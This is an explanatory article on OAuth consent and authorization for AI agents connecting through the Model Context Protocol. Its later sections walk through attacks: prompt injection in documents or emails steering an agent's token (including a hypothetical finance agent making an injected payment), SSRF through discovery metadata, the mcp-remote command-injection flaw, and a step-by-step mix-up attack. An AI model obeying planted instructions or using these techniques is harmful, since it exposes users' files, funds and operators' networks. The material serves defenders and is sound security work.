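# OAuth consent and authorization for AI agents that connect to third-party services

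## How OAuth gives an agent access to a person's account

OAuth is an open standard for delegated access. It lets a person give a program access to her account with another company without sharing her password. Most people have seen it as a page that names an application, lists the permissions requested for their mail or calendar, and has an "Allow" button. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses which operations to carry out, now get access to email, files, calendars and other services through the same kind of page.

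An attacker can abuse OAuth by leading an agent to connect to a service the attacker runs, or by getting the attacker's own program approved at a legitimate service. Both attacks use the ordinary steps of OAuth and don't require breaking any cryptography. They are hard to follow without knowing what each step is for.

Before OAuth, people usually had to give a program their password to let it access their data. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with that practice. The program had to store the password, typically in clear text. It gained far more access than it needed, and the account owner could not limit how long that access lasted. The owner could revoke one program's access only by changing the password, which also locked out every other program that used it. A breach of any one program exposed the password and all the data it protected.

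Hardt illustrates OAuth with a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer signs in at a server that the photo-sharing site trusts, so the printing service never handles her password. That server then gives the printing service a separate credential for the photos.

### The assistant, the file store and the four roles

Suppose a user keeps her documents at an online storage service and runs an AI assistant on her laptop. Today the assistant needs to read the contracts in one folder to summarize them for her. In a few weeks, it will need to edit them to correct some dates. The assistant reaches her files through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data.

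MCP has hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs, here the assistant with its interface and language model. Inside the host, each MCP client handles the connection to one server. The server offers tools, which are named operations such as searching a folder or replacing a line of text. When the model picks a tool, the host passes the call to the client, the client sends it to the server, and the server carries it out, often by calling another system. The July 2026 release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describe the same path when explaining how to use logs to trace a tool call from the host to any system behind the server.

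OAuth has four roles, and its word "client" is older than MCP's.

| OAuth role | What the party does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| User ("resource owner" in the standard) | Can grant access to the data | The person whose files they are |
| Client | Requests data on the user's behalf, with her authorization | The assistant |
| Authorization server | Signs the user in, asks for her consent, issues tokens | The storage company's sign-in service |
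| Resource server | Holds the data or performs the actions, and accepts tokens | The MCP server, which the storage company runs |

Strictly, the OAuth client is the MCP client inside the host, but the user sees only the assistant, so "the client" can refer to the whole application. One company may run the authorization server and the resource server as a single system. An outside company can also run the MCP server and connect from there to the storage service, which adds a second OAuth connection and a class of attack specific to this arrangement.

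The table has no row for the language model, and the servers treat the client as one party. A request arrives under the same name and with the same credential whether the user typed it, the model produced it after reading a stranger's document, or the host's own code generated it.

### From the first request to the first file

OAuth offers several ways to obtain access, and the authorization code flow is the one that matters when a person takes part. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the chapter of the MCP specification that governs these connections, sets out the steps in its July 2026 version. In the example, they are as follows.

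1. The assistant sends a request to the MCP server without any credential. The server refuses with the HTTP status 401 ("Unauthorized"). Its refusal carries the address of a metadata document and the scope, or named permission, that the operation needs: `files:read`.
2. The assistant fetches the document, finds in it which authorization server to use, and fetches that server's own metadata to learn where to send the user. Nobody has to configure any of this by hand.
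3. The assistant opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request in the browser's address bar carries a client ID, a redirect URI, the scope, a random value called `state`, a PKCE challenge, and a `resource` parameter that names the MCP server for which the assistant wants a token.
4. The user signs in on the authorization server's page. The assistant does not see what she types there.
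5. The authorization server shows her the consent screen, which ordinarily names the client and the scopes. She approves or refuses.
6. If she approves, the authorization server sends her browser to the redirect URI with a one-time authorization code, the `state` value and, if it supports this, its own identifier (`iss`).
7. The assistant checks the values that came back and sends the code straight to the authorization server, together with its PKCE verifier and the `resource` parameter. It receives an access token and perhaps a refresh token.
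8. The assistant repeats its original request with the access token in a header. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server, and returns the file.

Hardt gives two reasons for putting a code in the redirect instead of the token, even though this adds a step. The authorization server can authenticate the client when the client presents the code, and the token goes directly to the client without passing through the browser, where other software might see it. The code does pass through the browser, so it needs its own protection.

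### What each part of the request protects

The client ID lets the authorization server know which program is asking, so that it can show the right name and apply the right rules. It is an identifier and proves nothing by itself. Every installed copy of a desktop or phone application normally carries the same client ID, and anyone can read it out of the program. A secret packed into the application is no better, since every user has a copy of that too. OAuth's term for a client that cannot keep a secret is a public client, and the assistant on the laptop is one. (How a client obtains an ID at a service that has never heard of it is a problem in its own right, and MCP has changed its answer more than once.)

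The redirect URI is the address that receives the authorization code. Suppose an attacker builds a link with the assistant's client ID but his own address as the redirect URI, and a user clicks it. She would see the assistant's name on a genuine consent screen, and her approval would send the code to the attacker. To prevent this, the authorization server compares the address in the request with those registered for that client. The Model Context Protocol requires an exact match and allows only addresses that use HTTPS or point to the user's own machine.

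A token's scope limits the damage it can do. With `files:read`, the assistant can open the contracts but not change them. When the user later asks for the corrections, the MCP server returns a 403 error that lists `files:write` as the required scope, and the assistant has to send her back to the browser to approve the wider permission. She can grant only the scopes the service has defined, so if `files:read` covers the whole account, she can't limit access to one folder.

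The `state` value ties the response to the request. Without it, an attacker could begin a flow with his own storage account, stop once he has a code, and trick the user's browser into delivering that code to her assistant. The assistant would then connect to the attacker's account and save the next document she asked it to save there. A client that uses `state` discards any response whose value differs from the one it sent.

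PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) proves that the party redeeming the code is the one that began the flow. *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients* (Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal, 2015) describes the attack that PKCE prevents. A phone application can receive its redirect through a private address scheme, and some operating systems let two applications claim the same scheme. A malicious application can therefore claim an honest one's scheme. When the user approves a flow that the honest application started, the phone can deliver the code to the malicious application, which redeems it. Sakimura and colleagues acknowledge that the attack requires many conditions, but report that it had already occurred in practice.

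The remedy is a secret that lasts for a single flow. For each request the client generates a random string *v*, the verifier, of 43 to 128 characters. It then computes a challenge

*c* = BASE64URL(SHA-256(*v*)),

where SHA-256 is a hash function that nobody can practically run backwards and BASE64URL merely turns the result into characters that are safe in a web address. The request in the browser carries *c*. The authorization server stores *c* with the code. When the client redeems the code it sends *v*, and the server computes the hash again and compares. A thief who has the code, and even one who has read the original request and knows *c*, still lacks *v*. The standard also has a "plain" method in which *c* simply equals *v*; it stops a thief who sees only the response and fails against one who can read the request.

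MCP requires clients to use PKCE and to refuse to proceed if the authorization server's metadata does not show support for it. The protocol only recommends `state`, but PKCE also catches a code planted by an attacker, because that code is tied to the attacker's challenge, which the assistant's verifier will not match.

These protections keep an outsider from interfering with someone else's flow, but they don't stop a malicious program from starting its own. Such a program sends its own client ID, redirect URI and challenge, and it passes every check because the checks only test whether the values in a flow are consistent, not what the program intends to do. Only the authorization server's rules about which clients it accepts and the user's decision at the consent screen can then keep the program from getting access to the files.

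### Access tokens, refresh tokens and passwords

An access token is a string that represents the user's grant of certain scopes for a certain time. The client normally cannot interpret it. The string may be a reference that the server looks up, or it may contain the details of the grant, digitally signed. MCP clients send it as a "bearer" token, which means that anyone who has it can use it. A thief's requests would look legitimate to the server, so the specification recommends that access tokens be short-lived.

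A refresh token lets the assistant keep its access without asking the user to approve it again every hour. When the short-lived access token expires, the client sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token with the same scopes or narrower ones, without involving the user. Under Hardt's standard, the client sends the refresh token only to the authorization server and never to a resource server, so the MCP server in the example should never receive it. Authorization servers don't have to issue refresh tokens. If they issue them to public clients, MCP requires rotation, in which the client receives a new refresh token at each exchange and the old one stops working, to limit the use of a stolen copy.

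This exchange does not involve the user's password. She typed it once, at sign-in, and from then on the refresh token represents the permission she gave. If she later notices something odd in her account and changes her password, the assistant can still use its refresh token to keep reading from the account. So can any other client she has approved, including one she approved by mistake. A storage company may choose to cancel all grants when a password changes, but OAuth does not require it to.

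When programs held a user's password, changing it cut them all off at once. Hardt set out to improve on this, and OAuth lets the user remove one program and keep the rest, but she has to remove each unwanted program herself.

### How MCP acquired authorization

MCP did not originally include OAuth. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, MCP was designed for a single AI application connecting to a server process on the same computer. Such a server can get its credentials from the computer's own settings, and the specification still says that local servers should do this instead of using the OAuth flow. Remote servers are different because strangers can send them requests.

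*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) dates the changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The version of 5 November 2024 had no authorization framework and left authorization to whoever built a server. The 26 March 2025 revision added a framework based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The 18 June 2025 revision classed MCP servers as resource servers and required clients to name the server they want a token for (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The 25 November 2025 revision recommended client ID metadata documents, which are files at a web address that identify a client. The 28 July 2026 revision required clients to check which authorization server had answered them, and it deprecated the older procedure by which unknown clients register themselves (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Dhamsania's table, from mid-November 2026, ends with that revision.

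*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2023) is intended to replace OAuth 2.0 but is not yet a finished standard, and the July 2026 MCP specification cites it as a draft. The code flow differs little between the two versions, so a reader who knows OAuth 2.0 with mandatory PKCE knows most of what MCP uses.

The June 2025 change was the largest in practice. In the March version, the MCP server usually acted as its own authorization server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A client took the MCP server's address, dropped the path, and looked for the sign-in pages there. Anyone who wanted to offer a few tools over the web therefore had to build sign-in and token issuance too, or connect the server to an outside company's sign-in and manage two sets of tokens. Parecki (2025), who worked on the June text, explains that a dedicated authorization server now handles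 users and tokens instead of the MCP server, so the storage company in the example can keep its existing sign-in service.

Authorization has remained optional throughout these revisions. The March 2025 and July 2026 texts contain the same sentence making it optional, and both add that implementations over HTTP "SHOULD" conform. In internet standards, "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation that a developer may depart from for good reason. A remote server that asks nobody to sign in can therefore still be a conforming MCP server, and users cannot tell from the label "MCP" whether a service performs any of the checks in the code flow, or which year's rules it follows. Dhamsania argues that servers from the protocol's first year probably rely on assumptions that the specification has since dropped. He infers this from the dates and offers no survey of servers, but the inference is reasonable,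 because the old registration procedure still works for compatibility and nothing forces operators to upgrade.

### What OAuth assumed about a client

Hardt's printing service is an easy client to reason about. It prints photos, and its developers can register it with the photo-sharing site long before the first customer arrives. The customer is at her screen when it asks for access, and she wants the prints. OAuth does not strictly require any of these conditions, but its protections work best when all of them are met.

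Authorization servers rarely know an agent in advance. The March 2025 specification first recommended automatic registration because clients cannot know all possible servers beforehand, and registering by hand at each one would put users off. A later version describes a client and server with no prior relationship as the most common case. So the storage company's authorization server may be dealing with the assistant for the first time when it has to ask the user whether she trusts the assistant.

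The assumption that an application has a fixed function fails more thoroughly for an AI assistant. "This printing service wants to see your photos" tells the customer nearly everything about what will happen next, while "This assistant wants to read your files" tells her very little. The assistant might summarize a contract, compare it with a hundred others, or paste a paragraph of it into an email using another tool, depending on what she asks for and what the model reads along the way, including text written by other people. Even the assistant's developers cannot say in advance which permissions it will need. Before July 2026, the MCP specification cited this "general-purpose nature of MCP clients" to justify a fallback rule under which the client requests every scope a server lists if the server does not say which ones an operation needs. The July 2026 text keeps the rule but drops the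 explanation.

Agents only partly break OAuth's assumption that the user is present. OAuth needs the user at the consent screen, but not for long after that. Refresh tokens have let programs work in their users' absence since 2012, and a separate flow, for programs that act under their own authority, involves no user at all. A backup program can copy files at three in the morning, but its task is the same as when its owner set it up. If the assistant is working through the contracts overnight and finds that it needs `files:write`, someone has to approve the wider scope in a browser, and the user is asleep. The assistant can wait until morning or abandon the task. Its developers can avoid the problem by having it ask for permission to edit on the first day, even if the user only wants a summary at that point.

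## Whose authority an agent uses, and how it can be misdirected

An assistant that works on contracts overnight uses access its user approved earlier. It could reach the same files in two other ways, and which one it uses matters when someone later has to work out who read them.

An agent uses *delegated authority* when it has access on behalf of a particular user, as the assistant does after the authorization code flow. It uses its *own authority* when it has access under its own identity and no user takes part in the authorization. It *impersonates* the user when it presents her own credential, such as her password or the cookie that keeps her browser signed in.

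*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one token for another, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. In delegation, the program keeps an identity separate from the user's, while in impersonation the service can't tell the program from the user, within whatever rights the token carries. Neither term applies to a program that acts on its own behalf.

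Suppose the assistant reads one lease at two in the morning. The storage company's log might then contain one of the following entries. The entries are invented, but the standard's sample tokens include the fields `sub` (the subject of the token) and `client_id`.

```
Delegated:      02:00 read lease.pdf  sub=user@example.com  client_id=assistant
Own authority:  02:00 read lease.pdf  sub=assistant         client_id=assistant
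Impersonation:  02:00 read lease.pdf  sub=user@example.com  client_id=web-sign-in
```

With delegated authority, the company can see that the assistant read the file for this user, and it can cancel the assistant's grant without affecting her access. With own authority, the company can see which program read the file but not who asked for it, unless the assistant's operator keeps a record. With impersonation, the log shows the user reading her own lease, so she can't easily show that the assistant read it while she was asleep. The company also has no separate grant to cancel.

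A program can impersonate a user without learning her password. Under the token exchange standard, a server can exchange the token it received for one that a backend system accepts. Jones and colleagues note that if the server submits the user's token without anything that identifies the server as the acting party, delegation is impossible and the new token allows only impersonation.

Impersonation can cause problems even without an attacker. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a physician's agent that signs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's credentials. The portal gives it the full patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it produces a diagnosis without using the video, and the physician overlooks the caveat about this omission. If the agent had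 been identified to the portal as text-only, the portal could have flagged the video for human review.

*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, gives the example of Charlie, whose agent uses his subscription to a database of academic papers. The agent downloads hundreds of papers, the provider's monitoring flags the traffic as a possible attack, and the provider locks the account, shutting Charlie out too. OAuth has no standard field that marks a request as coming from an automated agent. A distinct client ID would let the provider block one program, but the provider still would not know what kind of program it was. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that the existing standards contain the parts needed to record who acts for whom but no consistent way to use them, so a service cannot count on getting the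 delegated entry shown here.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures from another publication showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, while the others run them on shared API keys (45.6%) or on credentials inherited from people. These figures are a rough indication at best.

### The confused deputy

A clean log entry does not prove that the user wanted the file read. An agent can have every permission it needs and still use it for the wrong person. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, after an incident described by Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). (Hardy designed operating systems and is not the Hardt of the OAuth standard.)

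The incident happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code, which was stored in a directory called SYSX. A customer could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also set the compiler to collect statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT, so they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. One customer learned that name and supplied it as the file for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the compiler destroyed the billing records.

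Hardy could not trace the problem to a faulty line of code. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have legitimate access to files in SYSX. A special check for (SYSX)BILL would have left every other sensitive file exposed. He concluded that the compiler drew authority from both the customer who ran it and its own license, but could not specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some applications needed more than two authorities, and some authorities did not involve files.

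The compiler's license is an example of *ambient authority*, permission that takes effect whenever a program names a target. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a building without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file by name, without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

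Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorizes its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would pass it another for the debugging file. A customer without access to the billing records could not pass a capability for them, even if he knew the name (SYSX)BILL.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal test for confused deputies among agents. Let *R* be the set of pairs (party, resource) in which the party may access the resource. An agent that accesses a target for a user is a confused deputy if

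(user, target) ∉ *R* but (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent, which has access for administrative work, provides them. The agent uses its own authority, and the operator can prevent the leak by checking the employee's permissions before the agent responds.

This test is never positive when authority is delegated, because the user is allowed to read her own contracts. The person who lacks access is a stranger whose document the assistant reads during the task. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this case, in which injected content steers an agent toward an attacker's goal and the agent uses its authority in an unintended way. One could adapt the formal test by replacing the user with the *source*, the party whose text led to the action. The adapted test is too broad, because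 a colleague's email may legitimately lead the assistant to open a contract that the colleague cannot see. It is also hard to apply, because no field in the token identifies the source.

### How far an OAuth token resembles a capability

Miller and colleagues describe a popular picture of capabilities as keys on a ring. The holder chooses a key and a door, and can copy the key for anyone. They don't discuss OAuth, but an access token fits the picture well. The client must present a particular token with each request, so its authority at the storage company is not ambient. The client can also pass on a copy of the token. But the token lacks the tie between permission and target that protected the billing records in Hardy's design. The file name is separate from the token, so a token that covers the whole account opens whichever file the request names.

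The resemblance is weaker still inside the assistant, where the language model normally names only a tool and a file, and the host's code attaches the token. The authority is ambient from the model's side, because naming a file is enough to open it. If a sentence hidden in a supplier's PDF leads the model to name `salaries.xlsx`, the storage company receives a valid token and a valid file name, much as Tymshare's operating system received a request from a licensed compiler naming (SYSX)BILL. A service could come closer to Hardy's solution by having the user pick the lease and issuing a token that opens only that file. The hidden sentence could still make the model name the wrong file, but the request would fail.

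Separate keys are not a complete answer. Miller and colleagues warn that a program which tries every key on its ring can become a confused deputy again, and that it has to keep track of the purpose for which it received each key. A programmer can write that bookkeeping into a compiler. A language model receives the user's instruction and the supplier's PDF as a single stream of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy" for this reason. As NCSC's *prompt injection is not sql injection* explains, the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from data. (Prompt injection means planting text that changes what a model does.)

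The Record's report on the NCSC's advice adds that traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. That claim is too broad if it includes capabilities, because a token for one file limits what the assistant can reach regardless of what text the model has read. But nobody can rely on the model to keep its authorities separate, so software outside the model has to do it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes "purpose-bound capabilities" along these lines, with a monitor that controls which of a model's proposed actions run.

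### Can an outsider direct the agent's authority?

The argument that an outsider can do this rests on three premises.

1. The agent holds authority that it can use without a fresh human decision.
2. Text written by other people influences which service the agent contacts.
3. Nothing checks that the user wanted the agent to contact that service.

If all three hold, anyone who can put text where the agent will read it can make the agent use its authority on a service they choose. For example, the agent could use its token to read a contract and then send the contents to an attacker, who never needs to obtain the token.

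The best reply to premise 1 is to make the authority very small. An assistant with `files:read` for one hour cannot change or delete a contract, however badly someone misdirects it. This is a good reason to keep credentials narrow, but the premise still holds, since the attacker may only want to read the files. The limit must also carry over when one agent passes work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in her inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent hands the task to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can authenticate its caller but can't detect that a stranger's email started the chain.

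The finance agent might not object. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

Premise 2 is false for an assistant that can contact only services on a fixed list, chosen in advance by the user or her employer. Nothing such an assistant reads can make it contact an unknown server, so the argument as stated does not apply to it. A weaker version of the argument still applies. For example, if the list includes an email service, planted text can lead the assistant to email a contract to the attacker, even though the email service is not malicious. A fixed list also prevents the assistant from using a server with which the client has no prior relationship, which MCP allows.

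Without a list, defenders can try to detect planted instructions or train models to ignore them. The NCSC's David C does not expect either to solve the problem, and recommends reducing the risk and its impact instead. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes his advice that a language model may not be a good fit for a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

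Premise 3 holds even though each token has an audience, the server named in the `resource` parameter, and no other server should accept the token. This restriction stops a malicious server from taking a token it receives and using it at the storage company. But the assistant sets `resource` to the address it is already connecting to. If that address came from planted text, the token's audience did too, and every check will pass.

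The consent screen is a stronger candidate because a person sees it, but the service's own authorization server displays it. An attacker who runs a service can use their own authorization server and write the consent page themselves, or skip authorization entirely, because it is optional in MCP. Even when the page is accurate, the user is only approving the assistant's use of her account at the service, when she needs to decide whether the service may receive what the assistant sends it.

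*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar gap when an agent obtains a new account, credential or computer. OAuth can authorize the request that creates the resource without determining whether the agent may use it. Zhu and Wang's design quarantines each new resource until a separate check establishes what it can do. In their tests, the design's rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang wrote both the rules and the sequences, so the results are evidence that the rules work as specified, but little evidence of how often they would stop an attacker in practice.

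The argument therefore applies in full to an assistant whose host lets it add services without asking anyone. If the host fixes the list of services, an outsider can't choose where requests go but still has some influence over the requests sent to the listed services.

### Malicious services and malicious clients

An attacker who wants the user's contracts can use two deceptions, which exploit different decisions. He can run a service and lead her assistant to it, or he can write a client and get it approved at the storage company.

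| | Malicious service | Malicious client |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker runs | The server to which the agent connects | The program that asks for access |
| Who is honest | The agent's host | The authorization server and the resource server |
| Whom the attacker deceives | The agent, or the user who adds the service | The user, at a genuine consent screen |
| What the attacker gets | Whatever the agent sends, and a chance to steer it with replies | A token for the user's data |
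| Where a check belongs | In the host, before it connects | At the authorization server, before it issues a token |

A malicious client can succeed against someone who has never used an AI agent. The term "confused deputy" can hide the difference between this kind of attack and one that misleads an agent, because the Model Context Protocol's security guidance uses it for an attack on MCP proxy servers, which connect MCP clients to a third-party service. The deputy in that attack is the proxy, an ordinary program, and the attack does not depend on misleading a language model.

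Suppose the user asks her assistant whether the rent clause in her lease is unusual. The assistant searches the web and finds a page that recommends an MCP server for comparing leases. The assistant's host allows it to add servers, so it connects to this one, which the user has never heard of, and sends it the clause.

If the server is malicious, this counts as deception by a malicious service, even though nobody lied to the user and she made no decision that anyone could have corrupted. The server asks for no sign-in, so there is no OAuth flow, consent screen or new token. The attacker gets the clause, but the storage company's log shows an ordinary delegated read, and the storage token has gone only to the storage company's server. Zhu and Wang's quarantine would probably not have helped, because they leave ordinary tool installation out of scope unless it creates something like an external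 account or credential.

If the server's operator is honest, the user may lose nothing, but the assistant has still sent part of her lease to a company she did not choose. Hardy observed that the compiler's debugging code was correct until someone added the home files license. Similarly, a feature that lets an assistant try out servers it finds on the web does little harm while the assistant has no access to private data, but becomes dangerous once the user connects her files.

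The attacker can also seek direct access to the user's storage account. His server replies that a proper comparison requires all her leases and supplies a link to the storage company's sign-in page. The page is genuine, but the client named on it belongs to the attacker. If she approves, he receives his own token and no longer needs the assistant. He runs a malicious service in his connection with the assistant and a malicious client in his connection with the storage company, so the distinction between the two applies to each connection, not to the attacker himself. A host that asked the user before contacting the unknown server could have stopped him at the start. The storage company learns of him only when his client asks for access, and it can then refuse the client or give the user enough information to refuse it herself.

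## What a malicious service can do during the connection

In the lease example, the assistant connected to a comparison server that required no sign-in. If the server had required one, the assistant would first have had to find out where to send the user, through a short exchange called discovery. Most of what the assistant reads during discovery comes from a server it has only just contacted, so a malicious server can attack before the user sees any sign-in page.

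In this example, which uses invented addresses, the attacker runs the comparison server at `https://mcp.leases.example` and an authorization server at `https://login.leases.example`. The storage company, which is honest, runs its MCP server at `https://mcp.storage.example` and its authorization server at `https://login.storage.example`.

### Which values the contacted server chooses

During discovery, the client follows a chain of addresses, most of which it takes from the response to its previous request. *RFC 9728* (Jones, Hunt and Parecki) defines the first document in the chain, the protected resource metadata, in which a resource server describes itself. *Authorization Server Discovery* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) sets the order in which an MCP client fetches the documents.

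| The client's step | Values the contacted server chooses | What the client should check |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a request without a token and receives a 401 response | The address of the resource metadata, the scopes to request | Whether the address is safe to fetch |
| Fetches the protected resource metadata | The service's display name, its scopes, its list of authorization servers | Whether `resource` is identical to the address the client first contacted |
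| Fetches the authorization server metadata | The addresses for sign-in, registration and token requests | Whether `issuer` is identical to the identifier from which the client built the metadata address |
| Opens the authorization address in a browser | Everything except the parameters that the client adds | Whether it is an ordinary web address |

If the 401 response contains no metadata address, the client builds one by inserting `/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource` into the address of the MCP server. The attacker then can't choose the metadata address, but still writes the document that the client finds there.

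The checks on `resource` and `issuer` keep one service from posing as another. For example, the attacker could publish metadata at `login.leases.example` that lists `https://login.storage.example` as its issuer. A client that didn't check the issuer against the metadata's location would then store the attacker's addresses under the storage company's name. MCP forbids clients to use metadata that fails this check.

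Neither check restricts the other fields. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, points out that an authorization server can publish any address as its token endpoint, including one that belongs to someone else. An MCP server can also list an authorization server it has no relationship with, and it can change the list later by sending a new 401 response. MCP clients therefore have to keep separate credentials for each authorization server. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts this rule among six refinements in the July 2026 revision, none of them new to OAuth.

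### Requests that the attacker could not send himself

Where the attacker's 401 response should give the address of metadata, it could instead give the address of an administration page on the client's own network. A client that doesn't check the address would request it. This is *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker gets someone else's program to send a request to a place the attacker can't reach. The client becomes a confused deputy that misuses the authority its network position gives it.

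Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* identifies three places where a malicious MCP server can plant such an address: the 401 response, the list of authorization servers, and the authorization server metadata. The attack works only if the client can reach something the attacker can't and fetches addresses without checking them. If the assistant runs in a data center rather than on the user's laptop, one valuable target is the cloud provider's metadata service. It has a fixed internal address, 169.254.169.254, and can give cloud credentials to a program that requests them from inside.

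The attacker sees the reply only if the client leaks it, for example by including error details in its next request to his server. Some requests do damage even if he learns nothing, because clients send POST requests to token endpoints, and a POST request to an internal service may change something there.

The client has to check the address before it fetches the document. It can compare `resource` with the contacted address only after the fetch, when the internal service has already received the request. MCP recommends that clients require HTTPS, refuse private and reserved network addresses, and apply the same rules to every redirect. An operator who hosts clients can also send their traffic through an egress proxy, a gateway that blocks requests to internal destinations even if the client's own check fails.

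These filters have gaps. The attacker controls the domain `leases.example`, so he can make it resolve to a harmless public address while the client checks it and to an internal address a moment later. Homemade filters often miss internet addresses written in unusual ways. A company with MCP servers on its own network can't block every private address. The guidance requires only that clients running on servers consider the risk and implement "appropriate mitigations", which leaves the choice of protections to each operator.

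Some developers leave these checks out. CraftedSignal, which aggregates vulnerability notices, lists CVE-2026-45609, a flaw in the mcp-security framework. When dynamic client registration was turned on, the framework processed untrusted discovery addresses without verifying them. Authorization servers face the same problem when they fetch a client ID metadata document from an address that an unknown client supplies.

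### An authorization address that runs a program

At the end of discovery, the client opens the authorization address, which normally shows the user a sign-in page. In 2025, a popular program called mcp-remote opened whatever address the server supplied, and a malicious server could use this to run commands on the user's computer. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), by the software security company JFrog, first described this remote code execution (RCE) flaw, identified as CVE-2025-6514.

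At the time, many hosts could connect only to local MCP servers. Mcp-remote ran on the user's machine, where the host treated it as a local server, and relayed messages to a remote server. The user added the remote server's address to a configuration file and restarted the host. Mcp-remote then contacted the server, received a 401 response, fetched the authorization server metadata and registered itself. It added its OAuth parameters to the authorization address and passed the result to a library function that opens a browser.

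On Windows, that function put the address in a command for PowerShell, the system's command shell, which could execute part of the address as code. An attacker only had to put a command in the metadata field for the authorization address. JFrog demonstrated full control over the commands. On macOS and Linux, the function did not use a shell, so an attacker could start programs but had limited control over their arguments.

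The flaw affected mcp-remote versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. JFrog's formal advisory, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), credits Or Peles with the discovery and rates its severity 9.6 out of 10. An attacker could exploit the flaw only if the victim connected to a malicious or hijacked server, or to a legitimate one over unencrypted HTTP on a network where the attacker could alter the traffic.

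JFrog describes this as the first full remote code execution on a client "in a real-world scenario". The phrase refers to JFrog's own demonstration against widely used software, not to an attack on a victim. An assessment in MITRE's public vulnerability record, *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), lists exploitation as "none". The assessment dates from 9 July 2025, the day JFrog published the flaw, so it is weak evidence about later exploitation.

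The victim never had a chance to refuse, because the command ran when the client tried to open the sign-in page.

If a client that runs inside a web page opens an address that begins with `javascript:`, the browser may run the rest of the address as code in the client's own page. The attacker's script can then steal credentials. Some of these clients also use a local proxy that starts MCP servers on the user's machine, and the script can use the proxy's credential to start other programs.

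The Model Context Protocol requires clients to accept only HTTPS authorization addresses, except for plain HTTP on the developer's own machine, and forbids them to open addresses through a shell. Clients need both rules. Checking how an address begins does not protect a client that still passes it to a shell, as JFrog showed by getting a program to run from an address that began with `http:`. Even a client that follows both rules will open any well-formed HTTPS page the attacker chooses, including an imitation of the storage company's sign-in page.

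### A code that reaches the wrong authorization server

In a *mix-up attack*, the client receives an authorization code from an honest authorization server and sends it to the attacker's authorization server. *RFC 9207* (Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett) traces the attack to the OAuth 2.0 authorization response, which does not identify the server that sent it. The attack requires a client that uses at least two authorization servers, one of which the attacker controls. An MCP client rarely keeps to one authorization server, because each MCP server it adds may bring another.

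Suppose the user has already connected the assistant to her storage account, and she now agrees to connect the lease-comparison service.

1. The assistant completes discovery and selects `login.leases.example`. It generates a `state` value and a PKCE verifier *v*, then opens the browser at the attacker's authorization address. The request carries `state`, the challenge *c*, and a `resource` parameter that names `mcp.leases.example`.
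2. The attacker's server immediately redirects the browser to `login.storage.example`. He copies `state` and *c* into the new request, adds the assistant's client ID at the storage company (which is not secret) with its registered redirect URI, and changes `resource` to `mcp.storage.example`.
3. The user sees the storage company's genuine consent screen with the assistant's real name on it, and approves. If the company skips the screen for clients she has approved before, she sees nothing.
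4. `login.storage.example` sends her browser back to the assistant with a code and the original `state`.
5. The `state` value matches. Because the assistant began this flow with `login.leases.example`, it sends the code and *v* to that server's token endpoint.
6. The attacker presents the code and *v* at `login.storage.example` and receives an access token for the user's files.

PKCE does not stop this attack, because the assistant itself gives *v* to the attacker in step 5. Resource indicators, OAuth's name for the `resource` mechanism, don't stop it either, because the attacker rewrites the request before it reaches the storage company and specifies the token he wants, which is one for the storage company's server.

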